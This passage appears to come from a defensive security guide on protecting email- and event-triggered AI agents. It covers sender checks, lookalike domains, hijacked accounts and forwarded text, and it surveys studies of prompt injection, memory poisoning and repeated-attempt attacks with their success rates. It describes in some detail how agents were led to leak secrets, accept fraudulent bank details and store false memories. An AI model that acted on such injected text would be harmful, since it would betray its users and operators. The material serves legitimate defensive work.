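Fortra also saw more two-step phishing. The attacker first sends what looks like a normal business inquiry, with nothing harmful in it, and sends the phishing link only if the victim replies. An agent that answers everyone will always reply. In AgentMail, for example, the separate reply list then applies to the second message. The support agent should therefore apply the same sender rules to every message in a conversation, however it began.

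### Lookalike domains

In 2019 the security company Check Point described how a Chinese venture-capital firm lost a million dollars meant for an Israeli startup. The attacker registered two domains that copied the companies' names with an extra "s" at the end, posed as each company to the other, and relayed edited messages between them until the firm sent the money to the wrong account. Because the attacker owned both domains, every message could have passed DMARC.

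Software detects lookalike addresses better than people do. A program that compares the full address character by character rejects `dana@examples.com` as it would any other unlisted address. The program should compare the encoded ASCII form of the domain, since domain names can contain letters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin ones.

A lookalike address can still succeed wherever a person or a model makes the comparison. An employee may copy it into the allowlist or approve it in a review queue. The support agent's model may search the customer database for "Dana Ruiz" and find the real customer's record, even though the program has verified only a lookalike address. The program should do this search itself, using the exact verified address.

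Removing the display name before the text reaches the model, as recommended earlier, doesn't remove every false name, because the model also reads the subject line. Fortra found a significant increase in fraudsters who put the executive's name in the subject line and the subject in the display name, presumably to avoid filters that look for executives' names among senders.

### A permitted sender's hijacked account

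In June 2023 Microsoft described an attack on banks and financial companies that started with a phishing email from a vendor's hijacked account. The attackers took over a recipient's mailbox and used it to send more than 16,000 more phishing emails, many to people the victim had recently corresponded with. When some recipients asked whether the email was genuine, the attackers replied from the same mailbox that it was, then deleted the exchange.

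Mail like this comes from the sender's normal servers with the normal signature, so it passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC. An operator should confirm an unusual request through another channel, because if the agent emails Dana to ask whether she really wants to release invoice 4471, whoever controls her mailbox will answer.

APWG's figures for business email compromise don't separate hijacked accounts from lookalike domains and false names, so they can't show how common this route is. They do show how much money is at stake for the payment-approval agent. The average wire transfer request was $61,732, up 45% from the previous quarter, and the number of attempts asking for a wire transfer rose by 88%. Fortra attributes much of that increase to one gang, so it may not last.

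*ClawSafety* examines what an agent does with a hostile message from a colleague. The researchers built 120 test cases around five jobs, such as running a company's payments or managing its servers. In 40 cases, the attack was an email that appeared to come from a colleague, placed among 14 to 20 genuine messages. The agent had done more than 40 turns of ordinary work for its user before it opened the inbox. The researchers ran each case three times per model and counted the majority result.

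With the OpenClaw framework, the email attacks succeeded in 45% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant of five models, and in 75% with GPT-5.1. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose to 62.5% in Nanobot, a lighter framework.

The researchers planted these emails directly in the inbox under a colleague's address. A real forgery of that kind would fail DMARC if the company's domain has a policy record. The results are therefore closer to what an attacker could achieve from a hijacked account, where the address is genuine, than to success rates against an agent that authenticates its mail.

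The agents did catch some attacks. They flagged emails that asked for credentials or API keys, even from senders with authority. When a single email from the treasurer announced new payment details, the agent compared them with five local files, found that the files agreed with each other but not with the email, and identified the email as business email compromise. It also rejected the new details when the researchers planted them in one more file. Attacks from unknown addresses failed, however the message was worded. Across all the test cases, including those that didn't involve email, Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action.

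The successful attacks fitted into a task the agent was already doing. An agent that refused to forward a file of secrets to a private address still included a sensitive value in a summary when a colleague asked for it in routine language. The agent also accepted a fraudulent bank routing number once the researchers had planted it in five places, including two sets of meeting notes and an audit trail. An attacker with only a hijacked mailbox may not be able to edit a company's audit trail, although a hijacked finance employee's account might give access to several of those files.

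In a further test of eight cases with Sonnet 4.6, the workspace named the user's colleagues, and the names matched the senders of the hostile emails. The agent leaked all 40 marked secrets. When job titles replaced the names and the attack stayed the same, it leaked 19 of them. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the model trusted a message more when it could match the sender to somebody it knew. A hijacked account provides that match, so builders shouldn't expect the model to be more careful because the program has verified the sender. A label such as "verified colleague" in the prompt could plausibly make it less careful.

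### Text that a permitted sender passes on

Much of the recent increase comes from a gang that Fortra calls Scripted Sparrow. The gang sends a company a fake invoice for executive coaching, along with a made-up email exchange between the coaching firm and one of the company's executives. Such an invoice would fail the address check if it were sent straight to the payment-approval agent. But an accounts clerk on the allowlist might believe the exchange and forward it with the words "please handle". The agent would then receive a verified request from a permitted colleague, with what looks like an executive's approval below it.

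That invented exchange doesn't have to contain any instruction to the model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that many attacks work by making a false statement that would justify the action if it were true. Their example is a travel refund request with the false statement that the department head has approved it.

To test this, they wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authorization, for example that company policy allowed the user's email assistant to send confirmations, and in the other it didn't. They gave the emails to two Meta filters meant to detect prompt injection. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

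Two models then received the emails, along with a tool for sending mail. Their user had asked only for a summary, so they shouldn't have replied to any of the emails. Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed an authorization and to 49.8% of the others. A version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim therefore made little difference in this test. Both models failed mostly because they replied to people when their user hadn't asked them to.

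Another of their results applies directly to forwarded mail. A message often contains several requests, and permission for one carried over to another in up to 65% of cases. If the clerk's note authorizes the agent to file an invoice and the invoice contains a request to update the supplier's bank details, the agent may do both.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that no fixed rule can solve the problem, because an agent must either accept some false claims of approval or reject some true ones. Their argument is informal and assumes the agent can't check the claim. For many claims, the program can provide a check. If a payment needs an executive's approval, the program can require a separate message from the executive's own verified address and ignore any approval that appears in somebody else's message. This applies the origin check to the approval as well as the trigger. The origin check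 can't settle claims about the outside world, such as whether a customer will leave if nobody answers today.

The wording of relayed text also affects whether a model flags it. *ClawSafety* compares three web pages with the same design and kind of target data. Sonnet 4.6 flagged the two with instructions to update a record, but accepted the one that only stated that two values didn't match. Three pages are too few for a general rule, but supplier mail consists largely of statements like "our bank details have changed", so a filter that looks for commands would miss the sentences that matter most.

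### Notifications from trusted services

In April 2025 the software developer Nick Johnson received a phishing email that Google had signed. The attacker had registered an app with Google and entered the text of a fake legal notice as the app's name. When they gave the app access to their own account, Google sent that account its standard security alert, which included the app's name. The attacker then forwarded the alert to Johnson. Its DKIM signature was still valid for a Google domain, so the message passed email authentication.

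This attack combined DKIM replay with relayed text. Calendar invitations, shared documents, e-signature requests and issue trackers can also relay an outsider's words. Attackers have already put hidden instructions in public repositories, in text that the platform delivers unchanged.

If an agent has to respond to notifications, the program can avoid much of this text. It can take the document or request identifier from the notification, fetch the record through the service's API, and check who created it. The program then treats a notification about an invoice from an unknown account like an email from a stranger.

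### What a single email did in tests

In the attacks described so far, someone had to prepare a domain, an account or a trusted go-between. Two studies examine how much an outsider can do with only an email address.

Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, assume an attacker who knows only the victim's email address. The attacker's emails imitate technical messages about a fault in the mailbox and present the attacker's action as the repair, instead of ordering the agent to act against its user's wishes. The agent then treats the repair as a step it must complete before it can finish its task.

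The researchers tried this on email agents built with four frameworks and six models. They had four goals: stealing mail, sending phishing emails to the victim's contacts, showing the user false information, and cluttering or deleting mail. They ran 20 trials for each combination of model and goal, and 353 of the 480 trials (73.5%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 57.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for DeepSeek V3.2.

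Under the same conditions, four standard templates from older attacks, which tell the model to ignore its instructions or pretend that its task is finished, succeeded in 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. A stronger older method, which uses a second model to keep improving the wording beforehand, reached 33.1%, so the fairer comparison is between a third for the older attacks and three quarters for the new one.

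Two other results help explain the gap. Without the invented fault, the success rate fell to 23.1%, and without the explanation linking the fault to the repair, it fell to 40.4%. Four widely downloaded spam and phishing filters flagged 5.0% to 9.2% of the messages, probably because they look for signs of fraud aimed at people, such as requests for passwords.

Wu and colleagues then tested 63 existing email-agent applications, using their own mailboxes and made-up private data. They report hijacking every one, across six models and ten public mail services, but they repeated each attack until it worked. With Gmail, 378 combinations of application and model took 696 attempts, a success rate of about 54% per attempt. That is still high, because an attacker can usually send a second email. Their total of 870 tests seems to count 63 twice, because the tests with GPT-5.2 and Gmail appear in both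 halves of the experiment.

They reported the problem to 67 vendors. Twenty-two acknowledged it, and the flaws that had received CVE numbers were still unfixed at publication.

The attacker in this design writes from an ordinary account and forges only the content of the message. If the account's domain authenticates its mail, the message passes a DMARC check. A closed allowlist would stop the attack unless it came through one of the routes above.

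Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study a slower kind of harm in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. Many personal agents keep a memory, often a set of text files that they load at the start of each session. The attacker sends one email that is meant to make the agent store a false fact or preference, say nothing about it to the user, and act on it in a later session. The researchers trained a small model to write such emails by having it practice on an imitation agent, then tested it on 56 cases it hadn't seen, with a real mail server and no feedback from the target.

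When the agent checked its mail on a schedule, all three steps succeeded in 87.5% of cases for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% for an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code software with Sonnet 4.6. Five handwritten attacks achieved nothing against either. When a user asked the agent to check its mail, the success rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%, and all six models in the study resisted the attacks better with a user present. This difference matters for event-triggered agents because they start without a user.

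In tests where the user asked the agent to report everything it had checked and done, the attack's complete success rate against OpenClaw dropped to 1.8%. But the agent still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. Asking for the report made the attack visible but did not prevent it, and nobody asks for one when an agent runs at night.

The success rates may be upper estimates, because the researchers started with 200 false memories and kept only the 108 that changed the behavior of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 when inserted directly. An attacker who picks a false memory without that test will waste some attempts.

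Zhang and colleagues call the failure "orthogonal to delivery authentication", because SPF, DKIM and DMARC show whether a domain authorized a message, not whether an agent should remember its contents. They list compromised accounts, attackers' own domains, forwarded messages, mailing lists and notifications as routes that pass these checks. They did not test this, because their experiments start with the message already in the mailbox. They justify that starting point partly by saying that mail interfaces such as Gmail's and Microsoft Graph's don't show agents the authentication headers. That is true of many ready-made connectors, but a builder's own program can request the headers from both.

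Memory makes the problem worse because it can carry a stranger's false claim into a later run that passes every check. Suppose the support agent has no tools when it reads a stranger's message, as recommended earlier, but can still write to its memory. It saves a false claim from the message, and a week later it answers a verified customer's question with that claim in its context. Runs for unverified senders should therefore not write to any memory that other runs read.

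### Why the success rates differ so much

Success rates in these studies range from under 1% to over 90% for what sounds like the same attack. *LivePI* helps explain the range. It connected OpenClaw to real test accounts for mail and chat, and ran 169 attacks against each of five models. Total success was between 10.7% and 29.6%, but attacks in group chats always worked, although the participant who sent them was unverified.

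There were 15 such group-chat attacks. Against the most resistant model, 18 of the 169 attacks (10.7%) succeeded, so only three successes came from the other attacks, and at most 6% of the 50 emails worked. The emails used ten kinds of wording from earlier research, and the result is close to what Wu and colleagues found for the older templates.

| Study | Wording of the attack emails | Success rate |
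|---|---|---|
| *LivePI*, most resistant model | Ten known types | 6% at most |
| Wu and colleagues, standard templates | Four known types | 4.6% to 8.1% |
| Wu and colleagues, own method | Imitates mailbox faults | 73.5% |
| *ClawSafety* on OpenClaw | Refined by hand to look like a colleague's routine request | 45% to 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues, scheduled runs | Written by a model trained for the purpose | 71.4% to 91.1% |
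| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | Fixed wording | Under 1% |
| Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian | Revised by an automated loop | 96.7% |

The models, tools and definitions of success vary between the rows, so small differences mean nothing. But the rows consistently show that current models resist well-known injection phrases and often fail against text written for the particular kind of agent. A builder who tests an agent with a public list of injection phrases may see almost no successful attacks and wrongly conclude that the content of mail is a minor risk.

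The last row is also relevant to the support agent, because an agent that answers every email gives attackers feedback that makes it easier to revise their attacks. Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 and early 2026. Newer models may resist these particular emails, but attackers can run the same methods again on those models.

### Whether sender checks would have stopped EchoLeak

EchoLeak is Aim Security's name for the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Fortune reported in 2025. It is often cited as the standard example of a zero-click attack, so it is a useful test case for the checks in the earlier sections.

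The attack started with an email from outside the company, containing instructions phrased as if they were meant for the person reading it. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email as background along with the employee's own files. The instructions made Copilot put private information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

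Anyone who could get an email into the mailbox could have done this. The attacker didn't need to impersonate anyone, so a message from their own domain that passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC would have worked. Requiring a DMARC pass would have stopped only an attacker who hadn't set up authentication.

An allowlist for triggers wouldn't have helped either, because the run was started by an employee asking a question they were entitled to ask. Copilot read the hostile email while answering it. The only sender check that would have blocked the attack as described is one that limits what the assistant may read, such as Microsoft's later option to keep external mail out of Copilot's answers. Even that rule would let the same text through if it came from a colleague's hijacked account or a colleague forwarded it.

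EchoLeak also took effect only after somebody asked a question that made Copilot retrieve the message. An attack on an event-triggered agent doesn't have this delay.

### What authentication still contributes

Defenders of sender checks can accept all of this and still reply that the checks block anonymous attempts, make attacks harder and make abuse traceable. Zhang and colleagues themselves call delivery filters necessary but insufficient. How well each of these points holds depends on the agent.

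The checks help the payment-approval agent a lot, because an attacker must first take over one of five accounts or persuade one of five people to forward something. Without the checks, anybody who learns the agent's address can try one of the emails described above as often as they like. The support agent gains much less, because a stranger with a new free mail account passes DMARC and is the kind of sender it is meant to serve. The checks do protect its existing customers, since a stranger can no longer obtain account details by typing a customer's address in the From line.

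The checks add little expense for attackers who use their own domains, which cost around ten dollars a year each. One payment of the average amount that Fortra saw requested would cover about 6,000 of them. Taking over a specific person's account requires more effort and carries more risk of discovery, so the checks add substantial effort and risk only where the allowlist is short and names individual addresses.

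Traceability helps mainly after an attack. An operator can block a verified domain or account, report it to a registrar or mail provider, and search for it in the logs. A forged address doesn't help in these ways, since blocking it would shut out its real owner. If one of the five colleagues' accounts turns out to be hijacked, the operator can list every run it started and every payment and stored memory that followed.

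But a trace often ends at another victim or at an account opened under a false name. It also comes too late for an attack that needs one or two emails and moves money within minutes. Traceability can limit the damage only if the program records the verified sender with each run and with everything the run writes, and somebody checks those records while a payment can still be recalled.

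## Working out how much each check removes

A builder can estimate how much these checks reduce an agent's attack surface. The builder first lists every route by which an outsider could start the agent or get text to its model, then marks which check closes which route. For each route that stays open, the builder estimates how many people could use it in a year, how often they could try, and how often an attempt would succeed. The result is rough, but it shows where most of the remaining risk lies.

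### Which check closes which route

The table covers the three example agents and assumes that every check works and fails closed. A route counts as closed only if an attacker would have to defeat the check itself to use the route.

| Route | Check | Payment-approval agent | Repository agent | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged email | DMARC pass | Closed | Not a trigger | Closed for customers' accounts |
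| Forged webhook | Signature, time limit, stored identifiers | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Genuine stranger | Allowlist, or write access on GitHub | Closed | Closed as a trigger | Open by design |
| Hijacked permitted sender | None; a shorter list narrows it | Open for five accounts | Open for everyone with write access | Open for each customer's own account |
| Relayed text | None | Open | Open, because maintainers start it on strangers' issues | Open |

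How much a check removes depends on which others are in place, and some are useless alone. Suppose the payment-approval agent requires a DMARC pass and accepts only five addresses, but its server doesn't verify webhook signatures. A forged event can then satisfy both the DMARC check and the allowlist, so they remove almost nothing. Adding the signature check appears to remove nearly everything. Builders should therefore judge the checks as a set and look first for a missing one.

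Together, the checks help the payment-approval agent most, because an attacker now has to go through one of five people. They help the repository agent less because it still reads what strangers write, although far fewer people can start it. They give the support agent little beyond protection against impersonation of its customers, because strangers can still write to it.

### The length of the list

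Every permitted account is one more that an attacker could take over. If h is the chance that an attacker hijacks a particular account within a year, n is the number of accounts, and hijacks are independent of each other, then:

```
chance of at least one hijacked account = 1 - (1 - h)^n
```

If h is 1%, the chance that at least one of the payment-approval agent's five accounts is hijacked is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. For a software project with 200 people who can start the agent, the chance is 86.6%. It passes 50% at 69 accounts.

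The best measured compromise rate for business accounts comes from Microsoft. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues estimated the rate for all commercial accounts from samples of accounts with suspicious activity between April and September 2022. They used these samples instead of reported hijacks because users who notice a hijack may just change their password and tell nobody. Over the five months, attackers compromised an estimated 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, and 0.0079% of accounts with it.

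The table shows these figures converted to a full year, assuming the rate stayed constant. It also includes an older Microsoft estimate of 0.5% of enterprise accounts a month, from The Register's *Enable that MF-ing MFA* (2020).

| Yearly rate per account | Basis | 5 accounts | 200 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Assumed | 4.9% | 86.6% |
| 5.8% | Microsoft's 2020 estimate | 26% | Nearly 100% |
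| 2.4% | Meyer and colleagues, without MFA | 11.4% | 99.2% |
| 0.019% | Meyer and colleagues, with MFA | 0.09% | 3.7% |
| 0.19% | Assumed: ten times the rate with MFA | 0.9% | 32% |

On these figures, 200 accounts with MFA are safer than five without it, so MFA matters more than the length of the list. But the compromise rate with MFA is probably higher today, because attackers have since turned to stealing sessions after users log in. Proofpoint's *From initial access to post-compromise abuse*, which covers more than 50 million accounts between November 2024 and November 2025, reports successful takeovers at 67% of organizations. Of those organizations, 59% had MFA on compromised accounts. Proofpoint sells protection against takeovers, and its figures don't give a rate per account, so the last row is only a guess at how much the rate may have risen.

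The averages also come mostly from people nobody singled out, whereas five people who can release payments are worth an attacker's time. Meyer and colleagues looked separately at 7,861 accounts with MFA where an attacker had tried a leaked password, and MFA failed to stop 1.44% of the attacks. If attackers held the passwords of all five people, the chance of at least one hijack would be about 7%, compared with 0.09% in the table.

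Figures per company are easier to find but hard to use. Sophos' *71% of Organizations Suffered At Least One Identity Breach* (2026) reports a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders, and Barracuda, another security company, reports that 34% of companies have at least one account takeover every month. We can't use either figure in the formula unless we know the size of the companies. Proofpoint's 67%, for example, would imply a yearly rate of 1.1% per account if every company had 100 accounts, but only 0.02% if every company had 5,000.

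### When hijacks are not independent

Hijacks tend to cluster within organizations. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts* (Shah, Ho and colleagues, 2020) studied Barracuda's customers and found that 68% of 653 hijacked accounts belonged to 6 of 111 organizations. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that one or a few attackers may have targeted those six. One hijack can also lead to the next. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) studied phishing sent from hijacked employee accounts and estimated that over 11% of the attackers took over at least one more employee's account.

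If the average rate per account stays the same, clustering makes a given company less likely to have any hijacked account, because the same number of hijacks falls on fewer companies. In the extreme case, where an attacker gets either all five accounts or none, the chance of at least one hijack is 1% instead of 4.9%. The formula therefore overstates the risk for most companies and understates it for the few already under attack.

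Clustering does more damage to a rule that two colleagues must approve a payment. If hijacks are independent, at the assumed 1% rate, the chance of losing both approvers' accounts in the same year is 0.01%. If every hijack of the first account carried an 11% chance of losing the second, it would be 0.11%, eleven times as high. This is a pessimistic use of Ho and colleagues' estimate, since the next victim could be anyone in the company, but an attacker who wants a payment approved has a reason to target the second approver.

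### Repeated attempts

A model that usually resists injection can still fail if an attacker keeps trying. The formula has the same form, with s as the chance that one message succeeds and k as the number of messages:

```
chance of at least one success = 1 - (1 - s)^k
```

At an assumed 5% per message, 20 messages succeed at least once 64% of the time, and three messages 14% of the time.

Five percent is within the range researchers have measured. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful thing and its reply to the user didn't reveal it. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation and knew which tool call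 to aim for, so the researchers regard the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Newer models can do better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on a 28-scenario successor to that competition's test. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, takes this as a sign that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks, though he considers it impossible to prevent injection in general.

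Several tests measured both a single attempt and a series of attempts, so we can use them to check how well the formula works. Besides the system card, they include a Gray Swan benchmark described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and an experiment on a 2024 model in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* from CAISI, the US government's center for AI standards.

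| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding tasks | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI | 57% | 25 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

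The formula's estimate is too high in every row because the chance of success differs from one situation to another. The clearest example is Anthropic's test of Opus 5 on tasks in a graphical interface. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%.

Suppose half of all agents fail on 10% of attack messages and the other half never fail. The average failure rate is still 5% per message, but the chance that at least one of 20 messages succeeds against a randomly chosen agent is 44%, compared with 64% if every agent failed 5% of the time. For an agent in the weaker half, the chance is 88%. A builder can only find out which half their agent belongs to by testing it repeatedly.

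The formula can also give too low a result. It treats the twentieth message as no more likely to succeed than the first, but an attacker can keep revising the wording, as in the automated loop described in the previous section.

### Limiting who may send, and how often

Even at Opus 5's 0.2%, the formula gives an attacker a 50% chance of success after 346 messages, which takes about two weeks at one message an hour. Anthropic notes that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection, but this helps only if someone is monitoring the agent, and an event-triggered agent may run for weeks before anyone reads its log.

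Safeguards around the model don't remove the problem either. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt, and in 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a browser test of Opus 5 with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, none of 1,290 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, that result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.23% (the 95% upper bound). At that rate, at least one of 300 malicious messages would succeed about half the time.

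An allowlist reduces the number of people who can make such attempts, and a limit on messages reduces how many each of them gets. The limit should cover more than one day, because in over a third of the hijacked accounts that Shah and colleagues studied, the attacker was active across a week or more. Suppose an attacker takes over the account of a supplier who may only ask about invoices, and uses injected text to try to get the agent to do more. A limit of three messages a day still allows 21 in a week. If each has the assumed 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. The program should also stop after a weekly total and wait for somebody to review the sender.

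For the support agent, a limit per address does little because an attacker can open new accounts. A shared limit for all unverified senders would work, but an attacker could use it up and shut out honest customers, so messages above the limit should go to staff.

### Comparing the remaining routes

The same sums show which open route deserves the builder's attention. For the payment-approval agent, assume again that each account has a 1% chance of being hijacked in a year. Assume the hijacker's request always works, because a plain request from Dana's account needs no injection. This is the worst case, since the request still has to match an invoice. Assume too that the five colleagues forward four documents with hostile text each year, and that the text in each document works 5% of the time.

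| Case | Hijacked account | Forwarded text | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, four hostile documents | 4.9% | 18.5% | 22.5% |
| Two people, four hostile documents | 2.0% | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| Five people, two hostile documents | 4.9% | 9.8% | 14.2% |

On these assumptions, cutting the list from five people to two lowers the risk by about two percentage points, and halving the number of hostile documents that reach the agent lowers it by about eight. Once the list is short, the builder gains more by keeping forwarded text away from the model. But if none of the five accounts had MFA, the chance of a hijack would be 11.4% at the measured rate, and adding MFA would come first.

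The checks hardly change the largest part of the support agent's risk, which comes from strangers' messages. If strangers send it 20 hostile messages a year and each has a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 64%, with or without the checks.

### What the estimate leaves out

Attackers respond to defenses, which the calculation ignores. If strangers can no longer write to the payment-approval agent, attackers have more reason to hijack one of the five accounts or send a colleague a convincing invoice, so the rates for those routes may rise. Proofpoint found that targeted attacks succeeded at 66% of organizations and untargeted ones at 29%, so an attacker who starts targeting a particular victim may well get in. Nobody appears to have measured how often people attacking AI agents switch routes.

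The percentages also don't measure the size of the loss. A wrong label on an issue and a $60,000 payment each count as one success, so the builder has to weigh each route by what the agent could do once triggered that way. The result leaves out any route the builder forgot to list.

Three kinds of data would help most. Identity providers could publish hijack rates by job and type of MFA, so that estimates for finance staff or software maintainers no longer rely on the average. Companies that investigate attacks on agents could report which route the attacker used, so that builders could compare routes using real cases. Operators can collect the third kind themselves by logging every message the checks refuse and counting how many permitted messages contain text from outsiders. After a few months, those counts can replace the assumed 20 messages and four documents.

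## Limiting what a verified message can do, and testing the checks

Wiz advises anyone who runs an AI agent on GitHub to control who supplies the input and to limit the damage if an injection gets through. The checks so far help with the first, but they don't stop an injection that arrives through a hijacked account, in forwarded text or, for the support agent, from any stranger. The operator therefore also has to limit what a run can do after it starts. Verifying the origin helps here too, because a program can give each source different rights.

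### Carrying the origin into the run

The program that verified the event should store its origin with the run, outside the text that the model reads. It can also tell the model who is asking, so that the reply suits that person. But when the model requests a tool, ordinary code should look up the stored origin and decide whether to allow the call. If the decision depended on a line in the prompt such as "sender: finance", an attacker could type the same line into an email.

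OpenClaw's `toolsBySender` setting limits which tools each requester can use. It identifies the sender from the messaging connection, never from the message text. Rules can also match display names, but builders should avoid this. Moltis, another agent program, is stricter. By default, it denies all tools to messages from outside the operator's own direct chat, even if the sender is on an allowlist. The operator can lift this ban only for the whole account, so other rules must then keep strangers away from the tools.

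OpenClaw's documentation warns that the setting doesn't authenticate anything else in the prompt. If Dana forwards a supplier's invoice, the run has Dana's rights even while the model is following an instruction the supplier wrote in it. Information-flow control addresses this by also tracking what the model has read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents one such system, FIDES. As *SPA* (2026) describes it, FIDES labels the model's context by how secret and how trustworthy its contents are. This label combines the labels of everything the model has seen, and FIDES checks each tool call against it.

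A simple version for trust alone looks like this:

```python
def read(run, item):
    run.trust = min(run.trust, item.trust)       # can only go down
    return item.text

def may_call(run, call):
    rule = RULES.get((run.agent, call.tool))     # no rule, no call
    return (rule is not None
            and run.role in rule.roles           # who started the run
            and run.trust >= rule.min_trust      # what the model has read since
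            and set(call.recipients) <= rule.recipients(run))
```

The last line limits who can receive the result. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the general rule that data may leave only if every recipient may read it. The support agent can therefore send a customer's record only to that customer's verified address, and this limit also applies to the Cc and Bcc fields.

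### Permissions for the three agents

| Agent and verified origin | May read | May do alone | Needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment: one of the five colleagues | The invoice and the supplier's record | Match the request and prepare the payment | Releasing the money |
| Payment: anyone else | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| Repository: write access | The code and filtered comments | Propose a change | Merging and publishing |
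| Repository: anyone else | The one issue they opened | Choose a label from a fixed list | Everything else |
| Support: address on file, DMARC pass | That customer's record | Reply to that address | Refunds and changes of address |
| Support: anyone else | Public help pages | Answer general questions | Anything about an account |

The payment tool should accept only an invoice number. The program then takes the amount and the bank account from the accounting system, so a sentence about new bank details in a forwarded invoice has no effect. Injected text can at most make the agent propose a different invoice that is already in the system. No tool should let this agent change a supplier's record.

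A verified person can also have broader permissions than they need. GitHub (2026) now lets an organization decide who may trigger workflows separately from who may write code. A project where 200 people can write code could let only ten of them start the agent. This leaves fewer accounts worth hijacking, and nobody loses access to the code.

### Confirmation through a second channel

A person has to confirm a payment through a channel that the requester's mailbox doesn't control, such as the finance system or a call to a number already on file. The finance system doesn't count if it accepts the same login session as the mailbox, because whoever hijacked Dana's session can then approve her request. The system should ask for a fresh second factor, and the approver should be a different person from the requester.

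The approver should see the supplier, the amount and the account number as the accounting system holds them, because a summary by the model could repeat an attacker's version. The approval should apply only to those exact values and expire after a day or so, and the program should ask again if any value changes. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that separates permission to trust some data from approval to perform an action. Likewise, a colleague's confirmation that an invoice is genuine should not count as approval to pay it.

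If the team pays hundreds of invoices a month, people will stop reading the approval requests. The program can then release small payments to accounts the company has paid before, and request approval only for new or changed accounts and for payments above a limit. It also needs a daily limit on the total it releases without approval, since an attacker who learns the per-payment limit can send several requests just below it.

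Sending an email can't be undone. Nylas recommends that code check every recipient against a list of permitted addresses and cap the number of messages, for example at 50 an hour. An agent that only sorts and drafts mail should have no tool for sending it. Nylas estimates that 5 to 10 percent of actions carry enough risk to need a person, but gives no data for this. It concedes that checking recipients doesn't detect hostile text sent to a permitted address.

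### GitHub's integrity filter

The repository agent starts when a maintainer asks, but then reads what strangers wrote. GitHub's integrity filter screens this material. The filter is part of GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June. When the agent requests issues, comments or pull requests, a program between the agent and GitHub, called the gateway, assigns each item an integrity level and removes those below the workflow's minimum before the model sees them.

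| Level | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| `merged` | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them |
| `approved` | Text by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from the project's own branches; everything in private repositories; trusted bots such as Dependabot |
| `unapproved` | Text by people who have contributed code, or are doing so for the first time |
| `none` | Everything else, including text from new accounts |
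| `blocked` | Text by accounts on a block list, which never reaches the agent |

The author of the workflow sets the minimum in its configuration:

```yaml
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: ["example/web-app"]
    min-integrity: approved
```

With this setting, the agent sees items at `approved` and `merged`. By default, GitHub applies `approved` to public repositories and no minimum to private ones. If the author leaves out `allowed-repos`, the policy covers every repository the agent's token can access.

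Maintainers can raise the trust level of a single item, such as a stranger's issue, by adding a particular label or, if the workflow's author has switched this on, by reacting with a thumbs-up. The gateway checks that the person who reacted is trusted enough. GitHub's documentation describes no such check for labels, which people with the triage role can apply, so an author who relies on labels should test whether a triage account can approve an issue this way. They should also test whether the stranger can edit the issue after it is approved.

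The levels depend on a person's relationship to the project. By GitHub's table, somebody who has filed ten useful bug reports but never contributed code falls under `none`, so a triage agent with the minimum at `unapproved` would miss most users' reports. Conversely, if a company's bot copies customers' emails into issues in a private repository, the filter would count them all as `approved`. Dependabot's pull requests can also quote release notes that outsiders wrote. In both cases the filter checks only the account that posted the text, not who wrote it.

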